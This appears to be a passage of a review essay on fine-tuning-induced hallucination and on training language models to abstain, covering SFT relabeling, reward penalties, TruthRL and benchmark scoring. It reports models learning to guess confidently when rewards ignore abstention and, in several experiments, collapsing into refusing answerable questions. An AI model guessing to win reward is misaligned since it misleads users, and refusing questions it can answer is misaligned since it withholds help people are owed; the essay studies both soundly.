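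The experiment is limited to one model and short answers. Another limit is that accuracy may fall either because the model has learned to answer without using what it has stored, as Schulman proposed, or because training has erased the stored fact. Gekhman and colleagues count both as hallucination.

### Falling back on a blind guess

Another experiment gives better evidence of a learned habit. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, began from the difficulty of learning unfamiliar answers one by one. A model can still reduce its loss on them by finding the single distribution of answers that does best on all of them together:

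$$P_{\text{unf}} = \arg\min_{P} \sum_{i \in \text{unfamiliar}} \mathcal{L}(P, s_i),$$

where $s_i$ is the training signal for example $i$ and $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss. In SFT this is just the mix of answers attached to the unfamiliar examples. Kang and colleagues predicted that the model would fall back on this "blind guess" whenever a new question was unfamiliar.

They tested the idea by fine-tuning Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on multiple-choice questions. In one training set, the correct answers to familiar questions were spread evenly across A to D, while those to unfamiliar questions were half B and half C. The resulting model favored the right letter on familiar test questions, but as the questions became less familiar, its answers drifted towards an even split between B and C. A second model, trained with all four letters equally common among the answers to unfamiliar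 questions, drifted towards an even split among the four.

In one experiment with trivia questions, the first model was trained with "I don't know" in place of the answers to unfamiliar examples. It said "I don't know" more often as test questions became less familiar, whereas a second model, trained on the true answers, gave more wrong answers. A third model was trained on just as many "I don't know" answers, but for examples chosen without regard to familiarity, and it abstained at about the same rate however familiar the question was. So the first model learned when to abstain because its training answers matched what it knew.

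These results support Schulman's diagnosis but weaken the case for his remedy. How a model responds to questions at the limits of its knowledge depends on how its training examples handled such questions. Trainers can change those responses with ordinary SFT once they have tested what the model knows. Gekhman and colleagues found the same with PaLM 2-S. When they relabeled the half of a training set that the model didn't know with "I don't know", its accuracy on the questions it answered was 61.8% both at the early stop and after 50 epochs.

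RL models also fell back on a default response to unfamiliar questions, and the reward determined which one. Kang and colleagues gave 2 points for a right answer and −3 for a wrong one. The model guessed if the score for abstaining was also −3, and abstained if that score was 0.

Relabeling is harder for long answers, because someone would have to rewrite each biography to leave out only the facts the model hasn't learned. RL avoids that work, but it needs a reward model, which also lacks some facts. Kang and colleagues trained one reward model on answers written by GPT-3.5, and its scores on unfamiliar subjects were far too high. They trained another on Llama 2's own answers, which were mostly false on unfamiliar subjects, so this reward model learned to give unfamiliar material low scores.

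An automatic fact-checker judged 47% of the claims in the standard SFT model's biographies to be true. RL raised this to 53% with the first reward model and 64% with the second. For plot summaries, the figures were 45%, 54% and 80%. Schulman would have expected this result, though much of the gain depended on correcting the same fault in the reward model that he had found in SFT.

### Imitating ChatGPT

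Schulman and Goldberg had both expected trouble for small models trained on ChatGPT's answers. For *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, published in May 2023, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT imitation data. The models picked up ChatGPT's style but not its accuracy. Crowd workers rated their answers as competitive with ChatGPT's, but more targeted tests showed that the models had closed little or none of the gap with ChatGPT on tasks that the training data didn't cover heavily.

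Goldberg had predicted roughly this, including the success at following instructions. But the smaller models already knew less than ChatGPT, so they would have been less accurate even if fine-tuning had done no damage. Gekhman and colleagues cite a comparison that comes closer to isolating the cause. In 2024 Lin and colleagues fine-tuned a model on text generated by a pretrained model, and separately on text from a version that could look up passages. Fine-tuning on the second kind of text made the model less factual, probably because the passages contained facts the model had not learned. Gekhman and colleagues add that Meta took such findings into account when it trained Llama 3, by keeping the instruction-tuning examples in line with what the model had learned in pretraining.

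### How new facts do the damage

Later work has examined which new facts are most harmful and what they change inside a network. In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) controlled what the model knew by inventing people, each with a birth year, a death year, a university and a major. They taught the model some of these facts by further pretraining, held others back to use as new facts, and set a third group aside for testing. The main experiments used Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model from Alibaba, with checks on models of up to 32 billion parameters.

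In one experiment, the training examples about one attribute, such as majors, were all new to the model, while those about the other three attributes were known. Accuracy on majors the model had already learned fell by more than half. It also fell on the other attributes and on real-world questions. These runs lasted only three epochs, which the researchers chose as a typical schedule, so serious harm doesn't require 50 epochs. Early stopping may therefore offer less protection than the PaLM 2-S results suggest.

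The share of new facts mattered less than their concentration. When the training set kept some known majors alongside the new ones, accuracy declined slowly until new facts dominated. Without the known majors, even a small number of new ones severely reduced accuracy. This could affect a company that fine-tunes a model on its own products, since the model may know none of them beforehand.

Dang and colleagues also measured attention, the weight a network gives to each earlier token as it produces the next. As the proportion of new facts rose, the model gave less attention to the person's name in the question and relied more on the words around it. Adding a few known facts near the end of training restored much of the attention to the name and greatly reduced the errors. Because fine-tuning had not included the test facts, their recovery suggests that the network had kept them but had stopped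 retrieving them properly.

Zucchet and colleagues concluded instead that training on new individuals quickly corrupts the associations stored in the network. Their networks had only about 44 million parameters and had learned nothing but biographies, so they may have been easier to overwrite. The two kinds of damage can also occur together.

If the model retains the facts, that favors Schulman's account over simple forgetting. But the habit seems narrower than a general tendency to guess. Dang and colleagues varied the wording and the meaning of their tasks separately and found that hallucination spread mainly to questions that shared words with the training examples, whether or not they were similar in meaning.

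## Does reinforcement learning teach a model when to say it does not know?

Schulman and Goldberg both wanted demonstrations to teach a model how to say "I don't know" and reinforcement learning to teach it when to say it. This can work only if the model has some internal sign of whether it knows an answer.

### Can a model tell what it knows?

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, a 2022 paper by Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic, reported evidence of such a sign. One of its measures of the model's confidence, P(True), is the probability the model gives to "True" when it is shown a question with a proposed answer and asked whether the answer is correct.

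Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, applied this measure to Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters. They calculated how often a randomly chosen right answer scored higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, which would be 50% of the time if the score were useless. With P(True), it was 77.9% on trivia questions from the TriviaQA dataset and 64.8% on the NQ-Open dataset. The raw probabilities were far too high, but rescaling them on a few hundred graded answers largely corrected that for TriviaQA. So the sign exists, as Schulman supposed, though it is weak on some kinds of question.

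Models often fail to act on their uncertainty even when they can detect it. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 to give Adam Kalai's birthday only if it knew it. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. When Terven and colleagues told Qwen3-14B how confident it had to be before answering, it still answered 79% of the trivia questions and got 43% of those wrong. Reinforcement learning would have to teach models to act on the uncertainty they can detect.

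### What the reward has to be

Later researchers mostly use a simple version of Goldberg's three-part reward, with 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and $-L$ for an error. Answering then pays when the model's chance $p$ of being right satisfies

$$p > \frac{L}{1+L}.$$

With $L=3$ the threshold is 75%. If a model is 80% likely to be right, the expected score for answering is $0.8 - 0.2 \times 3 = 0.2$ points, so it should answer. At 60% the expected score is $0.6 - 0.4 \times 3 = -0.6$, so it should abstain. With $L=0$ the threshold is zero, so even guessing a birthday at random, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, has a higher expected score than saying "I don't know".

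Most tests of language models set $L=0$. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found that nine marked answers either right or wrong and gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth used a graded rubric that might still score "I don't know" lower than a passable answer containing a made-up claim. They propose stating the penalty in the question so that a model can adjust its caution to it. A later version of the paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), appeared in *Nature*.

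A benchmark doesn't change a model's weights, though it influences which models developers choose to release. OpenAI accepts in *Why language models hallucinate*, its summary of the work for general readers, that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. But RL with automatic checking often uses the same right-or-wrong score as its reward, so there it directly affects the weights.

RLHF can be even worse. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that it rewards confident responses whether or not they are correct. Suppose a reward model gives 1 to a correct answer, 0.6 to a convincing false one and 0.3 to "I don't know" (these numbers are invented). A convincing answer then earns a higher reward than "I don't know", even when it is certain to be wrong. The incentive is better when raters can recognize the error, and Kalai and colleagues credit RLHF with reducing common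 misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

### Experiments with a penalty for errors

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, changed the reward and little else. For each question, the model writes a group of answers, and GRPO reinforces those that score above the group's average. Ordinary RL gave 1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else, so if a group held only false answers and abstentions, they all scored the same and the model learned nothing from them. TruthRL gave abstentions 0, so it favored abstaining in such a group. If the group also contained correct answers, it favored those. This pushes the model towards abstaining on questions it keeps getting wrong, without anyone labeling those questions in advance.

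The comparison covered four sets of factual questions. These averages are for Meta's Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters, which answered without documents to consult.

| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Right among questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the released model | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% | 38% |
| SFT on correct answers | 24.8% | 75.2% | 0% | 25% |
| RLHF | 20.7% | 57.8% | 21.5% | 26% |
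| Ordinary RL | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% | 37% |
| TruthRL | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% | 60% |

SFT and ordinary RL both eliminated abstention, as the arithmetic predicts. TruthRL's accuracy was 5.7 points lower than ordinary RL's, and its error rate was 42.8 points lower. With retrieved documents in the prompt, hallucination fell from 47.7% to 18.8%, while accuracy fell from 52.2% to 44.4%. These results are the clearest support for the second half of Schulman's claim, but that support has little to do with RL itself, since the same algorithm with the usual reward taught the model never to abstain.

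In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (2026), Jha, Mahajan and colleagues kept the penalty at 1 and varied the reward $r$ for abstaining, which moves the threshold to $(1+r)/2$. They trained two small models, Granite with 2 billion parameters and Qwen with 4 billion, on medical exam questions with four options and an added "I don't know". Before training and without that extra option, Granite got 46.8% right and Qwen 67.5%.

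| Reward for abstaining | Answering pays above | Granite: right / wrong / abstained | Qwen: right / wrong / abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49.1 / 50.8 / 0 | 60.6 / 39.3 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4 / 46.4 / 7.0 | 60.0 / 33.3 / 6.5 |
| 0 | 50% | 15.0 / 6.0 / 78.0 | 55.7 / 27.0 / 16.0 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48.0 / 10.3 / 41.0 |

The test set had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean little, but the trend is clear. In the first row, the 25% chance of guessing correctly among four options matches the threshold, and neither model ever abstained. In the last row, Qwen made about a third as many errors as before training, while Granite stopped answering altogether.

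RL can't reward a response the model never gives, a difficulty that Goldberg foresaw and that appeared on open-ended math problems. Before training, Granite answered "I don't know" to 0.03% of these problems. After RL alone, it got 66% right, up from 46%, but never abstained on the other 34%.

Jha and colleagues then tried what Goldberg had proposed, supervised abstention training followed by RL. In one version, they replaced a random 30% of the training answers with "I don't know". Granite then abstained on 39% of the math problems, got 35% right and got 26% wrong. In another, they replaced only the answers to questions the model had got wrong, and it ended with 44.4% abstentions, 21.3% right and 33.7% wrong. Both versions taught the model to abstain, but often on the wrong questions. Compared with RL alone, the random version reduced errors by 8 points but also reduced correct answers by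 31 points. The targeted version did not reduce errors. The researchers attribute this to the supervised stage, which left the model answering "I don't know" about 60% of the time, a habit that RL did not correct. The comparison is rough because the runs used different abstention rewards.

The same order of training has worked better on questions that have no answer, such as a math problem with an undefined variable. *Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) rewarded a 3-billion-parameter model for abstaining on these questions, and rewarded it more if it also identified what was missing. The model became competitive with the much larger DeepSeek-R1 on unanswerable questions. This task avoids the problem Schulman raised, because no model can answer these questions, so a labeler can mark them without testing what the model being trained knows.

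### Why a model may stop answering

With the abstention reward at 0, Granite answered 21% of the questions and got 15% of all questions right, so about 71% of its answers were correct. Those questions would have been worth answering at the 65% threshold too, so rarely meeting that threshold doesn't seem to fully explain why Granite abstained on every question.

*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) explains how this can happen. If a model answers nearly everything and is wrong often enough to lose points on average, the quickest way to lose fewer is to become less likely to answer in general. Because all questions share the network's parameters, the model also becomes less likely to answer questions it could answer correctly. Training then has fewer correct answers to reinforce. Soon almost every attempt is "I don't know", all attempts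 score zero, and the model has nothing left to learn from.

One might expect the KL penalty to pull the model back towards its original behavior. Let $v$ be the model's inclination to answer, so that it answers with probability $\sigma(v)$, and let $v_0$ be its inclination before RL. For a question that it would answer correctly with probability $q$, the combined push on $v$ is

$$\sigma(v)\big(1-\sigma(v)\big)\,\Big[(1+L)q - L - \beta(v - v_0)\Big].$$

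The first two terms in the brackets are the expected gain from answering, and the last is the restoring pull of the KL penalty. The factor in front multiplies both. It falls from 0.25 when the model answers half the time to about 0.001 when it answers one time in a thousand, so the reward signal and the KL pull weaken together. Meanwhile, the average reward rises from negative towards zero, which looks like progress on a training chart.

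To test this, Che and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on a mixture of trivia questions it could mostly answer and questions it mostly couldn't. They also tracked 500 other questions that it could mostly answer. Within ten training steps, the median probability of answering these fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less in all three runs. When forced to answer, the model was still right 94–97% of the time, so it had not lost the knowledge. In a control run, they removed the reward signal from the hard questions only, and the median stayed at 1.000. In a single run with a 7-billion-parameter model, the probability of answering also collapsed within ten steps, but the model began answering again after more than 6,000.

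The collapse requires the model's average accuracy to be below the threshold, so that answering everything loses points on average. That condition correctly sorts all eight runs in the table above. Granite's average accuracy of 46.8% is below the threshold only in the last two rows, where it abstained on 78% and 100% of questions, and Qwen's 67.5% is above it throughout. But the condition fails for another run, in which Granite, after supervised training on its own mistakes, kept answering over 90% of the medical questions with the abstention reward at 0.

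TruthRL's results are harder to explain. Che and colleagues suggest that its training questions were easy enough that answering earned more reward on average than abstaining. But on the test questions without documents, the original Llama model was wrong far more often than right, and after TruthRL training it still answered half of them. The way a model abstains may explain this. In the collapse experiments, the first token committed the model to answering or refusing, whereas TruthRL's models could phrase their own refusals, which those experiments did not cover.

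GRPO creates another problem because it divides each reward by the spread of rewards in its group. When a group contains one answer and the rest are abstentions, this division cancels the size of the penalty and leaves only its sign. A developer who sets $L=9$ to require 90% confidence then gets the 50% threshold of $L=1$.

The repair that Che and colleagues propose is to forbid abstention during training. The model answers every question and also reports a confidence $c$ between 0 and 1. Its score is

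$$\alpha Y + 1 - (Y - c)^2,$$

where $Y$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The squared term is smallest on average when $c$ equals the true chance of being right, and its pull on $c$ does not fade as the model becomes cautious. The first term is needed because a model could otherwise raise its score by giving answers it knows to be wrong and reporting zero confidence in them. Setting $\alpha$ above 1 rules that out. After training, the developer picks a threshold and shows only the answers that clear it.

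With this score, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 43% to 69%, and the share of questions it answered under a confidence threshold rose from 47% to about 80%. The researchers read the confidence from the network's internal state, so they have not shown that a model would state it reliably in words. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* describes a related method, which trains a model to output its probability of being correct and to abstain when that probability is too low for the level of risk the user sets.

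### Selecting answers instead

If a good estimate of confidence is what's useful, a developer might leave the answering model unchanged and train another model to make the estimate. Terven and colleagues compared this approach with RL. They trained Qwen3-14B with four RL recipes, three runs each, using a reward equivalent to the one above, and tested it at required confidences of 65% and 85%, neither of which had appeared in training. For the alternative, they trained a separate copy of the model, called a selector, on 8,000 of the original model's own answers, marked right or wrong, to predict whether an answer was right. The results below are for TriviaQA.

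| Method | Questions answered | Wrong among those | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, told the required confidence | 79.4% | 42.9% | −0.141 |
| Four RL recipes | 27.5–46.3% | 22.1–31.0% | −0.027 to 0.009 |
| Original model, filtered by rescaled P(True) | 20.2% | 23.0% | 0.024 |
| Original model, filtered by the selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | 0.042 |

All four recipes made the model much more selective, but the study did not find a consistent advantage for any one of them. RL scored lower than the filter, even though the best recipe answered more questions with a slightly lower error rate. That recipe abstained only two percentage points more often at the 85% threshold than at the 65% threshold, so it answered too many questions when errors were penalized most, whereas the filter applied the threshold set for each question.

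The RL runs were small in scale, with 504 training questions on a single machine, and a larger run might do better. The selector also needed little compute. Its three runs took under two hours in total, compared with nearly 24 hours for the twelve RL runs. But on NQ-Open even the selector scored −0.012, slightly worse than refusing every question.

### The supervised route

R-Tuning, a 2024 method, changes the answer to "I don't know" for training questions that the model fails, then applies SFT. Kang and colleagues found that this kind of relabeling works. Jha and colleagues tried a targeted version based on R-Tuning before RL.

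Wei and colleagues tested their own version of it in the TruthRL comparison. With it, Llama answered 19.9% of questions correctly and 33.5% incorrectly, and abstained on the other 46.6%. The model was right on 37% of the questions it answered, no better than the original model, so its abstentions were hardly selective. With Qwen2.5-7B, the method raised that share from 27% to 46%, but TruthRL reached 59%.

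The problem may lie more in the labels than in the supervised loss. Wei and colleagues sampled 256 answers to each question and relabeled the question only if every answer was wrong. A question the model got right once in 256 tries kept its ordinary answer, so training encouraged the model to keep guessing. TruthRL's reward favors abstaining when the model's chance of being right is below 50%. A fairer supervised baseline would relabel every question the model gets right less than half the time, but this comparison didn't include one.

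R-Tuning might count as RL under Goldberg's broad definition, because an external scorer decides the labels. But the model then learns to reproduce text that somebody else wrote, so R-Tuning is best seen as imitation learning that uses one round of the feedback Goldberg wanted. RL repeats the test throughout training, so its feedback reflects changes in the model's knowledge and habits, while R-Tuning's labels are fixed at the start.

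### Frontier models in late 2026

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a benchmark of factual questions from fields such as law, health and software engineering, deducts one point for a wrong answer and nothing for abstaining. Its hallucination rate is the share of questions a model answered wrongly, rather than partly or not at all, out of those it failed to answer correctly. On November 1, 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate of any model listed, at 4%. Che and colleagues note that at least 33 of the frontier models had a negative overall score on the benchmark's first version, a year earlier. The highest overall score is now 54 out of 100, on a harder set of questions.

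Knowing more and abstaining well remain separate abilities. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, but its overall score of 46 implies that it gave wrong answers to about 22% of the questions, or roughly two-thirds of those it didn't get right. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led the overall ranking and had a hallucination rate of 11%. The same arithmetic implies that it answered only about 59% of the questions correctly but gave wrong answers to fewer than 5%.

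Developers' own figures are less settled. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026) used archived copies to track changes to the launch post for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI first gave the model's hallucination rate as 4.2%, changed it to 2% the same afternoon and revised it again later. The figure for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went from 12.2% to 9.4% in the same edit.
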